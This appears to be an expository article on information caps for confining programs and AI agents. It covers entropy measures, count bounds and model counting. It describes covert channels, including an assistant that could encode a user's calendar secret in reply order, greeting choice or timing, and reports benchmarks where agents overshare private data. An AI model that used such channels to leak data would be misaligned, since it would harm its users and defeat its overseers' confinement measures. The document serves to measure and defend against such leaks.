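# Output entropy bounds on leakage and the trade-off between usefulness and confinement

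## Secrets, observers and the idea of an information cap

An information cap is a limit, in bits, on how much a system may reveal about confidential data through its outputs. The number of possible outputs limits how much someone who sees only those outputs can learn. A system with two possible outputs can answer at most one yes/no question about its data, and a system with 1,024 can answer at most ten. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers have worked since the early 1970s on running programs that handle private data without having to trust them. It applies equally to AI agents that read a person's mail, calendar and files and then write to other people.

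Suppose an assistant can read its user's calendar, and an outsider writes to ask whether the user is free on Tuesday at three. The slot is either empty or holds a medical appointment, a job interview or a meeting with the personnel department. The user wants the assistant to answer without revealing what kind of appointment any booking is.

The content of the slot is the *secret*, the data whose disclosure the user wants to limit. The theory treats it as a random variable, which has a known set of possible values and a probability for each. The outsider is the *observer*, who sees the outputs and tries to learn the secret from them. The *output set* contains all results of a run that the observer can tell apart. If the assistant can reply only "free" or "busy", and nothing else about the reply varies (such as its timing), the output set has two members. A *cap* is a limit someone sets, in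 bits, on what the system may reveal. One bit is enough for this task, while two would be enough to identify which of the four possibilities is true.

Even the one-bit answer reveals something, since "busy" rules out an empty slot. *CalBench* (2026), a test in which language-model agents with private calendars negotiate meeting times, therefore counts both what the agents reveal by stating their availability and what they reveal by mentioning unnecessary details of events.

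### Noninterference, and why useful systems break it

The strictest cap is zero, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined as *noninterference* in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test this, the machine runs a sequence of commands, then runs it again with the first group's commands removed. If the second group's outputs are the same in both runs for every possible sequence, the first group cannot send it any information. According to SRI, the research institute where the two worked, the definition went on to underpin military security policies.

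For a program with one secret input and one public output, the requirement is that the output must not depend on the secret at all. A calendar assistant that met it would send the same reply whether or not the slot was taken, so the reply would be useless to anyone trying to arrange a meeting. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* gives two older examples. An election must keep individual votes secret and publish the tally, but the tally depends on the votes, and a unanimous tally reveals every one of them. A password checker must reject wrong guesses, and each rejection lets the guesser rule out one password.

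Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, adds the example of a database that publishes an average, which breaks noninterference because a change in one person's record can change the published number. Goguen and Meseguer had deliberately excluded such cases. Their approach does not address what users can infer, logically or statistically, from information they are allowed to see. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, calls noninterference a good theoretical basis but "not sufficient in practice", and treats it as the special case in which nothing leaks. When a system has to leak some information to do its job, the designer has to ask how much it leaks.

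### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, had already posed that question in practical form. A customer gives data to a service, which is someone else's program. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by passing the data to the program's owner. Bad work produces wrong outputs that the customer can notice, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*, and he posed it for an arbitrary program. The program must be unable to leak the data, even if the restrictions stop it from working.

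His list of escape routes begins with the obvious ones. A program with memory can store the data until its owner next calls it, and a program that can write files or send messages can deliver the data that way. In one of the less obvious routes, a program alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine reads the pattern from how the system slows down.

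The bill can also leak the customer's data, because the service's owner must receive a copy and the amount charged can encode that data. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take far-reaching measures. For example, a bill in whole dollars from $0 to $1,023 has 1,024 possible values, so it can carry ten bits.

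One complete remedy Lampson described was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, but he judged this "quite impractical". Another, masking, lets the customer determine everything that the service puts into its bill and its side effects. The customer sets the bill, as a company does when it issues a purchase order, and the operating system makes the program's side effects match the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Because that enforcement can take substantial resources, Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to bound the capacity of the *covert channels*, the routes that nobody intended to carry information.

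That alternative is an early form of information cap. In one respect, the user of an AI assistant is worse off than Lampson's customer, because the main channel for leaks is the reply itself, and the user cannot fix its content in advance without doing the assistant's work.

### Measuring what an output gives away

A cap in bits needs a measure of uncertainty. Smith starts from the principle that, under any such measure, initial uncertainty should equal information leaked plus remaining uncertainty. Suppose the outsider knows the following odds for Tuesday at three.

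| Content of the slot | Probability | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 1/2 | free |
| Medical appointment | 1/4 | busy |
| Job interview | 1/8 | busy |
| Personnel meeting | 1/8 | busy |

*Shannon entropy* is the average uncertainty about a value X. The formula is H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), summed over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The calendar slot has 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

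*Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If the reply is "free", the outsider has no uncertainty left. If it is "busy", the three remaining possibilities have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so 1.5 bits of uncertainty remain. Each reply comes half the time, so the conditional entropy is 0.75 bits.

*Mutual information* is the difference between the two, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), and it measures leakage in the Shannon sense. For the calendar it is 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit. Smith's standard example is a program that copies the last 5 bits of a secret 32-bit number to its output. If all numbers are equally likely, the observer starts with 32 bits of uncertainty and ends with 27, so the program leaks 5. It does this by sorting the 2³² possible secrets into 32 groups of 2²⁷ each, and the output reveals the group and nothing more. (Smith assumes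 an observer with unlimited computing power, who can always work out which secrets belong to a group. Real observers sometimes cannot.)

The Shannon leakage of a deterministic program equals the entropy of its output. When a program makes random choices, the entropy can be higher than the leakage. For example, if the assistant tosses a coin to choose between opening with "Hi" and "Hello", the entropy of the reply rises from one bit to two, but the outsider still learns only one bit about the slot.

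Alvim traces the measurement of leakage back to Denning, who in 1982 defined it as a fall in entropy, and to Millen, who in 1987 related noninterference to zero mutual information. Smith objects that an average can hide a severe leak. He describes a program that outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and outputs 1 otherwise. For a 64-bit secret, its Shannon leakage is only about 8.2 bits, yet the observer learns the whole secret one time in eight. A second program, which always outputs the last 9 bits, leaks slightly more by the Shannon measure, but the observer then has only a one in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing the whole secret.

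*Min-entropy* measures the danger Smith had in mind, that an outsider guesses the secret correctly in one try. It is H∞(X) = log₂(1/V), where V is the probability of the most likely value of X. The best guess about the calendar slot is "empty", which is right half the time, so the min-entropy is 1 bit. After seeing the reply, the outsider guesses right every time if it is "free" and half the time if it is "busy", or 3/4 of the time overall. The remaining min-entropy is log₂(4/3), about 0.42 bits, so the leakage is about 0.58 bits. By this measure Smith's divisible-by-8 program leaks about 61 of 64 bits, which reflects its danger much better.

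Min-entropy leakage can also be much larger than Shannon leakage when the danger is slight. Suppose a password is one of a million equally likely strings and an attacker may test one of them. The test raises the attacker's chance of then guessing the password from one in a million to two in a million. That doubling is a min-entropy leakage of exactly 1 bit, while the Shannon leakage is about 0.00002 bits, so a leakage figure means little unless the reader knows which entropy was used.

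Both figures also depend on the odds, which the person setting a cap may not know. *Capacity*, the largest leakage that a system allows over all probability distributions on the secret, removes that dependence. For the last-5-bits program it is 5 bits. Leakage can be lower than capacity, as in Smith's election example, where six voters each choose between two candidates and can produce seven tallies. If every voter decides by tossing a coin, close tallies are more common than lopsided ones, and the Shannon leakage is 2.33 bits. The capacity is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, which the system reaches when the odds make all seven tallies equally likely. Publishing the tally in the coin-tossing case raises an observer's chance of naming all six votes correctly from 1/64 to 7/64.

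### Honest systems and worst-case systems

All of these formulas take the system's behaviour as given. In practice a great deal depends on why the outputs vary.

An honest system's outputs vary with the secret for ordinary reasons. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model assistants a memory of a user's life and had them answer routine requests about hotels, travel and meals. The memory also held records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble, that the task did not require. A second model then read the reply and guessed the fact. If an assistant books a room and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, an observer can probably guess that the user has diabetes, even though the assistant never mentions it.

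When told not to overshare, three of the five models named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases. The guesser's first guess still exposed it in 13.0% to 21.0% of cases, after subtracting the rate for control replies written without the sensitive records. A case counted as exposed if any of five sampled replies gave the fact away. This comparison resembles min-entropy leakage, which also compares the chance of a correct guess with and without the evidence but takes the ratio of the two, where Huang and colleagues take the difference.

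Honest systems can be much clumsier than that. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested fifteen agents that work across a user's applications, with no attacker involved. Twelve of them disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios, and the average rate was 67.9%. The scenarios came from an automated search for situations that induce disclosure, so the rates are useful for ranking agents but do not predict everyday behaviour. In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a contact named Nora a quick status update based on the to-do list, and it sent her all twelve items, including those about the vet and the plumber.

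These experiments gave the assistant no reason to signal, but a worst-case system uses every free choice to do so. Lampson's arbitrary program is one such system. Alvim describes another, in which a corrupt user with high clearance can grant or withdraw an accomplice's permission to write to a file. The accomplice tries to write, reads success as a 1 and failure as a 0, and can receive any message this way, one bit at a time.

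The calendar assistant has free choices too. Suppose its reply offers three open slots, in any order, after a "Hi" or a "Hello". There are six orders and two greetings, so twelve different replies would serve the outsider equally well. Because twelve is more than four, an assistant that shared a code with the outsider could report exactly what the user is doing on Tuesday at three, in a message that would look normal to anyone else.

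Alvim also retells an example by Wittbold and Johnson that isolates the difference between the two kinds of system. A machine draws a random bit x and shows it to a privileged user, who then enters a bit y. An outside observer sees only whether x and y differ. If the user picks y without regard to x, the observer learns nothing about y, because x is random. But the user can also send the observer a message by entering x to send a 0 and the opposite of x to send a 1, and the message arrives intact every time. The machine and its two outputs are the same in both cases, but the leakage is zero in the first and one bit per turn in the second.

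The *count bound* is the theorem that leakage is at most log₂ of the size of the output set, because an observer who can see only N different things can tell apart at most N cases. It holds even for the worst-case system. With two possible outputs, at most one bit leaks per turn, whoever operates the machine and whatever the probabilities. A measured rate like that of Huang and colleagues cannot guarantee this, since it describes how certain models behaved under certain prompts, and their guesser did not share a code with the assistant. But the count bound can exceed what an honest system leaks, because it includes choices the system could use to leak but doesn't. The assistant with twelve possible replies has a bound of about 3.6 bits even if it picks the order and the greeting at random.

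The count bound allows a yes/no answer to leak only one bit, but the limit rises quickly for the kind of work people want from agents. A message of 200 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet can take 2¹²⁰⁰ values, so the bound allows it 1,200 bits, enough to carry a 128-bit encryption key nine times over. Reports are far longer, programs can vary in their names and layout, and an agent with tools also chooses which actions to take and in what order. It is much less clear for such outputs than for "free" and "busy" whether a cap can be tight, meaning low enough to protect the secret and still close to what the task needs.

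## What a cap of k bits guarantees

A cap of k bits limits a system to 2ᵏ outputs that the observer can tell apart. Seeing the output therefore multiplies the observer's chance of correctly guessing anything about the secret by at most 2ᵏ. Suppose an attacker has a one in a million chance of guessing a six-digit code. If a system with access to the code is capped at 3 bits, seeing its output raises the attacker's chance to at most eight in a million.

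This guarantee follows from the count bound, which has a short proof for each of the two leakage measures. In both proofs, S is the secret, Y is the output and N is the size of the output set.

### Two proofs of the count bound

The Shannon proof relies on the symmetry of mutual information. On average, the observer learns as much about the secret from the output as someone who knew the secret would learn about the output. Leakage is therefore also

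I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S).

The term H(Y|S) cannot be negative, so leakage is at most H(Y), the entropy of the output. That entropy is the average of log₂(1/p(y)) over the outputs, and because the logarithm curve bends downward, an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. The average of 1/p(y) is Σ p(y) × 1/p(y), which adds 1 for each possible output and comes to N. Therefore

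I(S;Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ N.

The guessing proof needs no entropy at all. Suppose an observer has a rule that turns each output into a guess about the secret, and that the rule succeeds with probability p. Someone who sees no output can still use the rule, by picking one of the N outputs at random and treating it as real. With probability 1/N the pick matches the true output, and then this blind guesser says exactly what the real observer would have said. The blind guesser therefore succeeds with probability at least p/N. No blind method can do better than naming the most likely secret, which succeeds with probability V, so p/N ≤ V, and

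p ≤ N × V.

Taking logarithms gives a min-entropy leakage of at most log₂ N.

For example, an outsider who sees the calendar assistant's answer does best by guessing an empty slot after "free" and a medical appointment after "busy", and is right 3/4 of the time. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between "free" and "busy" and then applies the same rule is right half as often, 3/8 of the time. This is less than the 1/2 that a blind guesser would get by always saying "empty".

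The bound holds even in the worst case because the argument doesn't depend on the odds or on how the system works. However, N must include every output that the observer can distinguish. An observer who can also choose inputs, like the outsider choosing which slot to ask about, may be able to reach different outputs with different choices. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proved that for a deterministic system it is enough to count the outputs possible under each of the observer's strategies and take the largest count.

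Smith proved that the bound is exact when the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, so the min-entropy leakage equals log₂ N. Such a program sorts the M possible secrets into N groups, one for each output. An observer who knows the group can only guess one member of it, and that guess is right for one secret in each group. The observer therefore succeeds for N of the M secrets, whatever the sizes of the groups, while a blind guesser succeeds for one. Improving on the count bound requires knowing more about the system or how likely each secret is.

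### Average entropy and the number of messages

The Shannon proof bounds leakage by the entropy of the output, which can be far below log₂ N. Smith's divisible-by-8 program shows why it is unsafe to cap that entropy instead, even though a system that usually sends the same short message would then use little of its allowance.

For a random 128-bit key, the entropy of that program's output is 7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × 128, or about 16.2 bits. The table compares that program with one that always copies the last 17 bits of the key.

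| | Outputs the key if it is divisible by 8 | Outputs the last 17 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of the output | 16.2 bits | 17 bits |
| Possible outputs | 2¹²⁵ + 1 | 2¹⁷ |
| Count bound | 125 bits | 17 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key afterwards | 1/8 | 2⁻¹¹¹ |

A cap of 16.5 bits on output entropy would approve the program that gives the key away one time in eight and reject the program that leaves an attacker practically no chance. A cap of 2^17 (17 bits) on the number of possible outputs would reject the first program and approve the second.

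Average compressed length has the same defect. An efficient code for the divisible-by-8 program could use the single bit 0 for the common output, and a 1 followed by 125 bits for a key. Messages would then average 16.6 bits, and a monitor that tracked average traffic would detect nothing unusual while one key in eight leaked in full. Limiting the maximum compressed length does work. If no message may exceed 17 bits, there are fewer than 2¹⁸ possible messages, so the count bound is just under 18 bits.

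The expected number of guesses is no safer as a measure. An attacker who sees the output of the divisible-by-8 program still needs more than 2¹²⁶ guesses on average to find the key, even though a single guess is enough in one case out of eight, because the other seven cases take so many guesses that they account for almost all of the average.

A cap on average leakage does give some protection, through a classic result called Fano's inequality. It sets a minimum for the chance of a wrong guess:

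chance of a wrong guess ≥ (H(S|Y) − 1) / log₂(M − 1).

For the 128-bit key and a Shannon leakage of 16.2 bits, the inequality allows an attacker up to a 13.4% chance of guessing the key. The divisible-by-8 program comes close, at 12.5%, which is why Smith says the inequality cannot in general be strengthened much. For the program that copies the last 17 bits, the inequality allows about 14%, but the true chance is 2⁻¹¹¹. For a random n-bit secret, an average cap of k bits allows a guessing chance of about k/n, while a count cap of k bits allows only 2ᵏ/2ⁿ.

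Mutual information was designed for communication, where a sender uses a channel many times and the average determines how much gets through. Mestel points out that this setting doesn't fit an attacker who receives only one or a few outputs. If one person's key leaks in full and seven other people's keys do not, the average understates that person's loss.

### Observers with other goals

So far we have assumed that the observer wants the exact secret, but a real observer may be satisfied with part of it or something close to it. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced *gain functions* to cover such cases. A gain function g(w, s) gives a score between 0 and 1 to the guess w when the true secret is s. An observer without the output makes the guess with the highest expected score, while an observer with the output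 can make the best guess for each output. The *g-leakage* is the logarithm of the ratio of the expected score with the output to the expected score without it.

If a guess scores 1 when it matches the secret exactly and 0 otherwise, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. A score that falls with distance from the true location can model someone who wants to know roughly where a person is. A score of 1 for any guess that gets a person's gender right models someone who only wants to know their gender.

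How much a leak matters can depend on the attacker's goal. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) describes a database with a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users. A program picks a user at random and publishes that user's name and password.

- For an observer who wants the whole database, this leaks 10 bits out of 10,000.
- For an observer who wants one particular user's password, it leaks 1.016 bits out of 10.
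- For an observer who wants anybody's password, it leaks 10 bits out of 10, because the chance of success goes from 1/1,024 to certainty.

Leaking only 10 bits of a 10,000-bit secret can be enough for an attacker who needs to get into just one account.

The guessing proof extends to all such goals. The blind guesser still picks the true output with probability 1/N and then earns the same score as the real observer. Otherwise, its score is at least zero. So the blind guesser's expected score is at least 1/N of the real observer's, and seeing the output multiplies the best expected score by at most N. The argument requires scores that are never negative, but it still covers an observer who loses something by guessing wrongly, if making no guess earns more than a wrong guess.

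Alvim and colleagues proved a stronger result, the "miracle" theorem. For every gain function and any prior probabilities of the secret, g-leakage is at most the system's min-entropy capacity, which is never more than log₂ N and can be less. Anyone setting a cap can therefore calculate one bound on leakage without knowing what observers want. This is useful because what observers can learn from the same information may change. A person's favourite dish may be harmless today but a sign of illness once researchers link diet to disease. The theorem also covers an observer who makes several guesses after seeing the output.

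Gain functions still help compare systems with equal capacities. For example, the divisible-by-8 program and a program that always reveals all but the last three bits of the key both have a capacity of about 125 bits. An attacker who can make three guesses has a 3/8 chance of finding the key with the second program, but a 1/8 chance with the first. If a wrong guess triggers an alarm, the divisible-by-8 program is more dangerous, because the attacker can tell from its output when a guess is certain to be right.

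### Facts that are not in the data

An observer may also want something that the system never handled. The Secure Shell protocol (SSH), which people use to log in to remote computers, sends each keystroke in its own packet. An eavesdropper can use the timing of the packets to narrow down what the person typed. The system's secret input here is the timing of the keystrokes, which is only statistically related to the password the eavesdropper wants.

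Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, built a measure for this situation. They let the observer's target be any quantity U with a finite number of values that depends on the secret S, possibly with some randomness, as long as the output depends on U only through S. *Maximal leakage* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output can raise the chance of guessing U, over all possible choices of U. If maximal leakage is ℓ bits, then for every target

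chance with the output ≤ 2^ℓ × chance without it.

Maximal leakage provably never exceeds log₂ N. The designer controls the factor 2^ℓ but not how guessable the target was to begin with.

Issa and colleagues showed that maximal leakage stays the same if the observer chooses what to guess only after seeing the output, or tries to maximise some other non-negative gain. Counting near misses as correct guesses cannot increase it.

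Correlated facts had been a problem in research on database privacy. Cynthia Dwork, who introduced differential privacy, gave the example of an observer who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. The observer can then work out Turing's height from a database of Lithuanian women's heights, although Turing isn't in it. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proved in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that the system's capacity also limits this kind of leak, whatever correlations are discovered later. Mestel then replaced their upper limit with an exact formula. A cap on what a calendar assistant reveals therefore also limits what outsiders can learn from it about the user's health or job prospects, provided the assistant's only information about these comes from the calendar.

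### Randomized systems

For a system that makes random choices, the number of outputs can overstate the danger. The exact min-entropy capacity is

log₂ Σ max P(y|s),

where P(y|s) is the probability of output y when the secret is s. For each output, one takes the largest such probability over all secrets, then adds these maxima over the outputs. The formula also gives maximal leakage, as long as every secret considered is possible.

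The observer's chance of guessing right after seeing the output is the sum, over outputs y, of the largest value of P(s) × P(y|s) for any secret s. Replacing each P(s) with V, the probability of the most likely secret, cannot lower this sum. Since V is the observer's chance before seeing the output, the output multiplies that chance by at most the sum, over outputs, of the largest P(y|s). If all secrets are equally likely, the factor is exactly that sum. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, credit earlier work with the proof that equally likely secrets give the maximum. Since no probability exceeds 1, the sum is at most N, which is the count bound again. It equals N only if every output is certain to appear for some secret.

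*Randomized response*, a method for asking sensitive yes/no questions, is a simple example. If each person gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4, then "yes" and "no" each have a maximum probability of 3/4 across the two possible true answers. These maximums add up to 1.5, so the capacity is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585 bits, compared with the 1-bit bound from counting the two possible outputs. An observer who started with even odds can guess the true answer correctly 3/4 of the time instead of half the time.

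The Shannon capacity of the same system is only 0.19 bits. Issa and colleagues used this kind of system to prove that no fixed multiple of mutual information is a safe substitute for maximal leakage. If the chance of a flipped answer is 45%, the Shannon capacity is about 0.007 bits and maximal leakage is 0.14 bits, roughly nineteen times as much. As the chance approaches 50%, both go to zero but their ratio grows without limit.

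A measured leakage of zero can also be misleading. In their work on capacities, Alvim and colleagues consider a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 7% of those without it. If one person in 125 has cancer, the best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, because even after a positive test the chance of cancer is only about 9%. The min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, but the capacity is log₂(0.90 + 0.93), or 0.87 bits.

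An observer who wants to identify the patient could exploit the test. Suppose the result belongs to one of 125 equally likely patients, and the observer knows which one has cancer. Without the result, the observer names the right patient with probability 1/125. With it, the observer names the patient with cancer if the test is positive and any healthy patient if it is negative. This guess is right with probability 1.83/125, an increase by exactly the factor that the capacity allows. Issa and colleagues proved their formula with the same technique, which they call "shattering". They split each likely value of the secret into many equally unlikely pieces and let the observer guess the piece.

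The gap between the count bound and the capacity is wider in other systems. The program that publishes one random user's password has 1,024,000 possible outputs, so its count bound is almost 20 bits. Each output has a probability of at most 1/1,000, so the maxima add up to 1,024 and the capacity is 10 bits. If the calendar assistant really chose among its twelve harmless variations at random, without regard to the calendar, each would have probability 1/12 whatever the secret. That choice would have a capacity of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, compared with a count bound of 3.6 bits.

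The difficulty is knowing the probabilities. Issa and colleagues found that the number of observed runs needed to estimate maximal leakage from data grows at least as fast as N/(θ log N), where θ is the probability of the rarest secret. For a 200-character message with 2¹²⁰⁰ possible values, no feasible amount of testing would be enough. A language model that appears to choose its greetings at random may be following a pattern that nobody has looked for.

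A designer who adds the randomness outside the model does not have to trust the model. Issa and colleagues showed that a chain of processing steps leaks no more about the secret than any single step in it can leak about its own input. If a small separate program receives the assistant's "free" or "busy" and flips it one time in four, each reply leaks at most 0.585 bits, however the assistant behaves. But one answer in four is then wrong, which few people arranging a meeting would accept.

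Adding noise may not cap leakage at all. If the secret is a normally distributed number and the system adds normally distributed noise before publishing it, maximal leakage is infinite, however large the noise. This is because the published number can take infinitely many values, and very large ones still indicate very large secrets. Rounding the number to one of 16 values limits leakage to 4 bits. Issa and colleagues concluded from such examples that adding independent noise often performs badly by this measure, and that grouping values does better.

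### Where the guarantee is weak

The cap limits the observer's chance of guessing the secret to a fixed multiple of what it was beforehand, so the guarantee's value depends on how hard the secret already was to guess. The table gives the highest chance of a correct guess under each cap.

| Secret | Chance without the output | Cap of 1 bit | Cap of 10 bits | Cap of 20 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
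| Random 128-bit key | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ | 2⁻¹¹⁸ | 2⁻¹⁰⁸ |
| Random six-digit code | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.1% | no guarantee |
| Password, if 1% of users choose the most common one | 1% | 2% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Content of the calendar slot | 50% | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A cap guarantees nothing once it reaches the min-entropy of the secret, because it then permits a 100% chance of guessing the secret. This happens at a low cap for passwords, because people choose some far more often than others, and at 1 bit for a yes/no fact with even odds. A deterministic system has either one output, which leaks nothing, or at least two, for which the count bound is at least 1 bit. A cap between 0 and 1 bit therefore requires randomness. With the flipped answers from randomized response, an observer's chance of guessing the calendar slot is at most 75%.

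The probability to multiply by 2^k is that of the easiest guess that would do harm. In the password database, this is the 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing somebody's password, which a 10-bit cap allows to become a certainty. The tiny chance of guessing all 1,000 passwords matters only if the attacker needs all of them. The starting probability must also account for everything the observer already knows. Someone who has narrowed a six-digit code down to a hundred candidates starts at 1%, and a 7-bit cap allows that to become a certainty too.

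The guarantee concerns a ratio, so leaks of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. Going from a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ is a 10-bit leak, and so is going from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. The difference between the two chances is negligible in the first case and almost 1 in the second. Alvim and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large. Issa and colleagues prefer the ratio because the targets they have in mind, such as passwords, are hard to guess. They also derive a limit on the difference, showing that a leak of ℓ bits can raise the chance of success by at most 1 − 2^−ℓ, which is one third for 0.585 bits.

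Ratios are also much easier to compute in the worst case than differences. The largest ratio for guessing the exact secret takes only a sum of maxima. Alvim and colleagues proved that deciding whether the largest difference over all odds exceeds a threshold is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for large systems.

The guarantee is an average over outputs as well. A password checker has two outputs and a count bound of 1 bit, but an attacker who tries a one-in-a-million password and is told "correct" now knows it for certain. The bound still holds because this output is so rare. Issa and colleagues showed that an output with probability p can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 1/p, so a one-in-a-million output can turn a one-in-a-million chance into certainty. Someone who cannot accept even rare disclosures needs a limit for each output, which requires a *pointwise*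 measure, one that assesses a single output. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) includes one based on the number of guesses an attacker needs. Pointwise measures can be too strict to be useful. Smith describes a worst-case measure of this kind under which a password checker scores as badly as a program that prints the password.

Finally, counting outputs ignores how much computation an attacker would need to recover the secret. If a system encrypts the secret properly and publishes the result, the count bound is the full length of the encrypted text, even though no realistic attacker could decrypt any of it. Cryptographers instead use *semantic security*, a standard introduced by Goldwasser and Micali. It requires that the encrypted text give an attacker with a realistic amount of computing time only a negligible advantage in guessing anything about the message. The encrypted text is safe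 to publish by that standard, and the count bound is much too pessimistic.

The guarantee is also useless for some secrets if the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer can work out a private encryption key from the matching public key, so the chance of finding it is already 100% without the output. Here the guessing proof is more useful than the entropy formulas, because it also applies to observers with limited computing power. The blind guesser does the same computation as the real observer, plus the trivial work of picking k random bits. So if nobody with a given amount of computing power can find the private key with probability above p, nobody with slightly less computing power and a k-bit output can find it with probability above 2ᵏ × p.

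## Counting everything the observer can tell apart

To find the count bound for a real system, an analyst first identifies the observer and lists every feature of a run that this observer can see. The analyst then counts the values each feature can take, multiplies these counts together and takes the base-2 logarithm. Most mistakes are in the list, because an overlooked feature can carry as much information as the ones in the specification.

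### A calendar reply, field by field

Suppose the calendar assistant answers meeting requests by filling in a form with four fields: a yes or no, one of five kinds of meeting, one of 365 days and one of 48 half-hours. The requester can receive 2 × 5 × 365 × 48 = 175,200 different forms, so the count bound is 17.4 bits. That is a lot for some secrets, because a cap of this size would let the chance of guessing a random six-digit code rise to 17.5%.

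A real reply usually varies in more ways than this. The table adds a remarks box, the order of the four fields, and the assistant's response time.

| Feature | Possible values | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1.0 |
| Kind of meeting | 5 | 2.3 |
| Day | 365 | 8.5 |
| Half-hour | 48 | 5.6 |
| *The four fields together* | *175,200* | *17.4* |
| Remarks, 40 characters from 64 symbols | 64⁴⁰ | 240.0 |
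| Order of the four fields | 24 | 4.6 |
| Response time | 100 | 6.6 |
| *Everything together* | *about 2²⁶⁹* | *268.6* |

The remarks box can hold almost fourteen times as much information as the four fields together. Allowing remarks shorter than 40 characters adds only 0.02 bits, because nearly all possible strings are the full length. The order of the fields matters because programs often exchange forms as lists of named values, and the receiving program usually ignores their order. The assistant can therefore choose any of 24 orders without causing an error. There are 100 distinguishable response times if replies take up to ten seconds and the observer can tell apart delays that differ by a tenth of a second.

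Multiplying is exact only if every value of one field can occur with every value of the others. If a "no" always comes with the other three fields blank, there are only 87,600 + 1 possible forms, or 16.4 bits, so the product overestimates the count, which is safe. The count can also fall if the observer already knows part of the reply. When someone asks about a particular day and time and a separate program copies these into the form, only ten replies remain possible, or 3.3 bits. If the assistant does the copying itself, all 175,200 still count, because it could write down a different day.

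The count depends on what the observer can see. Someone who intercepts the reply on the network may be unable to read it, but McDonald and Bar Or (2025) point out in *Whisper Leak* that the encryption used for web traffic doesn't hide a message's length. If the remarks can have any length from 0 to 40 characters and everything else has a fixed length, the eavesdropper sees one of 41 lengths and one of 100 response times, which makes 4,100 combinations, or about 12 bits.

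The owner of a website that the assistant consults is also an observer, because they see the assistant's requests. Under the accounting rules in *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, an outgoing request counts as its full length in bits, because any byte could encode a secret. A 100-byte web address therefore counts as 800 bits, even if the page is public and harmless. If the assistant can only choose from a list of N addresses, the choice counts as log₂ N bits.

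### Counting the outputs of a program

A form's possible outputs are easy to count because somebody has defined its fields. For an ordinary program, the number of outputs depends on what the code does with the secret, which can be hard to work out by reading the code. *Model counting* automates this by translating the program into a logical formula whose solutions are the program's possible runs, then counting the different outputs among them. In the simplest version, a solver finds one run, the tool adds a condition that excludes that run's output, and the solver looks for another run, repeating until none is left. Suppose a program divides a secret number by 4 and outputs the remainder plus 1. The solver finds the outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then no more, so the program leaks at most 2 bits.

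This takes one search per output, which is too slow for large output sets. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) reports that more sophisticated exact counters scale badly and may fail even on trivial examples. Approximate counters give a result that has a stated probability of being within a stated margin of the true count. The margin matters little here, since an error of a factor of two changes the bound by only one bit, but the true count may lie outside the margin.

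Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, asked the easier question of whether a program has more than N outputs. Their tool analyses N + 1 copies of the program, which share a public input but can have different secrets. It assumes that the first N copies produce N different outputs and searches for a case where the last copy produces yet another. If a complete search finds no such case, the program leaks at most log₂ N bits.

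They tried this on reported security flaws in the Linux kernel, using pieces of code between 63 and 237 lines long and leakage limits of 6 or 7 bits. The checks took from 1.5 to 99 minutes. One flawed function compared a length with a maximum, but a user could supply a number so large that a later subtraction wrapped around, and the function then returned the secret. Counting only the outputs the programmer intended would have missed this leak. In some cases the tool also proved that the official repair had removed the leak.

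Even a 7-bit limit requires 129 copies of the program, and the calendar form would require 175,201. Phan's *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) cut the time for analysing kernel code from hours to seconds by counting solutions more directly. He described most earlier methods as either efficient but possibly very loose, or precise but inefficient.

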